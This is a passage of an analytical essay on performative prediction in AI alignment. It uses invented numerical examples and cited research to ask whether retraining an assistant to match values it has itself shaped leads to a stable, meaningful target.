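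Some responses do jump, as in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Yudkowsky's banana, which you want only if the AI predicts that you won't, has the same structure. Teenagers who reject whatever their assistant seems to favour might behave like this too. Outside such cases, a self-consistent target exists even if the system has shaped every value that people hold. The sceptic is therefore wrong that there can be no target, but could still ask whether a self-consistent one is worth having.

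### How much has to come from elsewhere

An invented example shows how the answer depends on the strength of the system's influence. Let $m$ be the importance that an assistant gives to privacy, from 0 to 10, and suppose that people who live with it come to value privacy at

$$v(m) = (1-b)\times 10 + b\,m.$$

The 10 is the value the rest of people's lives would lead them to, and $b$ is the assistant's share of the influence. The first assistant gives privacy no importance. After each round, the developer sets $m$ to whatever people now value.

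| Assistant's share, $b$ | $m$ after one, two and three rounds | Rounds until $m$ is within 1 of 10 | Gap between the first assistant and its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Never | 0 |

As long as $b$ is below 1, the only self-consistent target is 10, and retraining eventually reaches it. Partial shaping therefore leaves a definite target. Older technologies may have helped to produce the 10, but this doesn't matter as long as the assistant didn't. If $b$ is 1, people value privacy exactly as much as the assistant does, so every $m$ is self-consistent.

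The last column shows a problem with measuring alignment by the gap between a system and its users. The more the first assistant shapes people, the better it appears to match them. Kanwal and Tran write that a standard of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want in order to win their compliance.

*The message hidden within the pattern* argues that its "reverse alignment problem" is already under way, because value capture leads people to adopt the simple proxies that machines can measure and maximise. The article cites work on emotion recognition, in which software turns messy inner states into quantities that can be tracked. If people began to describe their feelings in the software's categories, the software would seem more accurate even though nobody had improved it.

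A developer who knew the form of the equation would not have to wait 22 rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds are enough to calculate both the strength of the influence and the stable point. With $b = 0.9$, $m$ rises by 1 and then by 0.9. Each rise is nine tenths of the one before, so the rises add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. However, a small measurement error can halve the result. If the developer measured a total rise of 1.8 after the second round instead of 1.9, the answer would be 5. The calculation also fails if the strength of the influence changes over time, unless the developer makes further assumptions.

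Hardt's main result is a better reply to the sceptic. It applies to data that combine a "stable signal", such as the quality of a video, with the effect of the model's own prediction, such as the extra views a video gets because the platform promotes it. Even when the model's influence is much stronger than the stable signal, retraining can settle on predictions proportional to that signal if developers add a large enough penalty on large predictions. A small independent element in people's values might therefore be enough to give retraining a direction. But the result assumes that such an element exists, and the size of the final prediction depends on the penalty.

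The proportions also change if a system influences some values more than others. In Hardt's model, influence adds to the signal without diluting it. Without a penalty, a signal $s$ stabilizes at $s/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the influence. Suppose people's independent concerns for health and convenience are both 1, but $\beta$ is 0.5 for health and 0.9 for convenience. Retraining settles at 2 for health and 10 for convenience. The target is self-consistent, but it gives convenience five times the weight of health instead of equal weight.

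The independent element may itself change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats each round's data as a mixture of one part that responds to the model and another that changes for outside reasons. A larger outside share helps retraining stay close to the stable point, but rapid change in the outside part makes that point harder to follow. In the privacy example, if the 10 drifted steadily, the assistant would trail it by two rounds of drift when $b$ is 0.5 and by ten when $b$ is 0.9.

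### Whether anything stays put

Something in real people would have to correspond to the 10. Kanwal and Tran cite research on Schwartz's theory of basic values, which finds that people in different cultures organise their values around a small set of shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. A structure found across so many cultures is unlikely to be the product of any one technology, and much of this research predates chatbots.

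But a shared structure doesn't determine how much weight people give to each value. Two people can both care about security and achievement but rank them in opposite orders, and an alignment target needs the ranking. People's priorities can also change while the structure stays the same, as they briefly did among the chatbot users Rahman and colleagues studied.

Ronald Inglehart's work, which Kanwal and Tran also cite, is about the priorities. He argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as newer generations replace older ones. Large surveys in many countries link differences in values to economic security and the stability of institutions. If core values form early, a trial with adults could find that $b$ is close to 0 even if $b$ will be 0.5 for children who grow up with assistants.

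Partial shaping is also less reassuring over several generations. The equation fixes the outside influence at 10, but much of what children learn away from their assistants comes from parents who have lived with assistants too. Suppose that the outside influence equals the previous generation's value, and that $b$ is 0.5. If every assistant gives privacy no importance, the value people place on it falls from 10 to 5, then to 2.5 and 1.25, although no assistant supplies more than half of the influence on anyone. If developers instead retrain each later assistant on the parents' values, the decline stops at 5. People and assistants then agree, but they would have agreed at 8 if the first assistant had valued privacy at 6.

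Children in every generation fall ill, feel pain and get lonely, whatever their parents valued and whatever their AI assistants tell them. These experiences probably keep people valuing health and company to some degree, which gives developers more to work with than the sceptic allows. A similarly constant influence is harder to identify for privacy, because people's ideas of it have depended so much on the technologies that threatened it.

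### Two targets that both match

Even when technology only partly shapes values, there can be more than one self-consistent target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people whose assistant is set to weight privacy below 5 get used to sharing everything and value privacy at 2, while people whose assistant is set to 5 or more come to expect discretion and value it at 8. An assistant set to 2 matches its users, and so does one set to 8. A developer who starts at 4.9 and retrains the assistant to match its users will end up at 2, while one who starts at 5.1 will end up at 8.

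The developer can't choose between these targets by how well they match people's values, because the gap is zero for both. Asking the users may not help either. Each group would probably prefer what it was used to, like the residents who would have approved of their city centre with or without cars. More data would only support the target the developer had already reached. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model.

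The developer could begin with what people value today. If they value privacy at 6, retraining leads to 8, which seems to respect their wishes. But if an earlier app had encouraged them to share more, and they now valued privacy at 4, the same procedure would lead to 2. The target would then depend on which starting date the developer chose.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe a similar problem for whole societies. When people, institutions and AI systems all adapt to one another, several lasting arrangements are usually possible, and some are much better than others. They think the danger is that a society will settle into a bad arrangement, not that it will fail to settle. The timing or scale of a release, or the design of an interface, may determine which arrangement a society reaches, and leaving it later may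 be difficult or impossible.

In one of their scenarios, junior doctors learn to read scans with an AI system's annotations, and senior doctors lose the skill of reading them unaided. Both groups confirm the system's suggestions, and it learns from their confirmations. The doctors and the system could end up agreeing almost perfectly while missing the same tumours. The mistake would eventually become clear as patients got worse. No comparable outcome would show that people value privacy too little, so anyone who thinks that 8 is a better target than 2 needs a reason other than how well the assistant matches its users.
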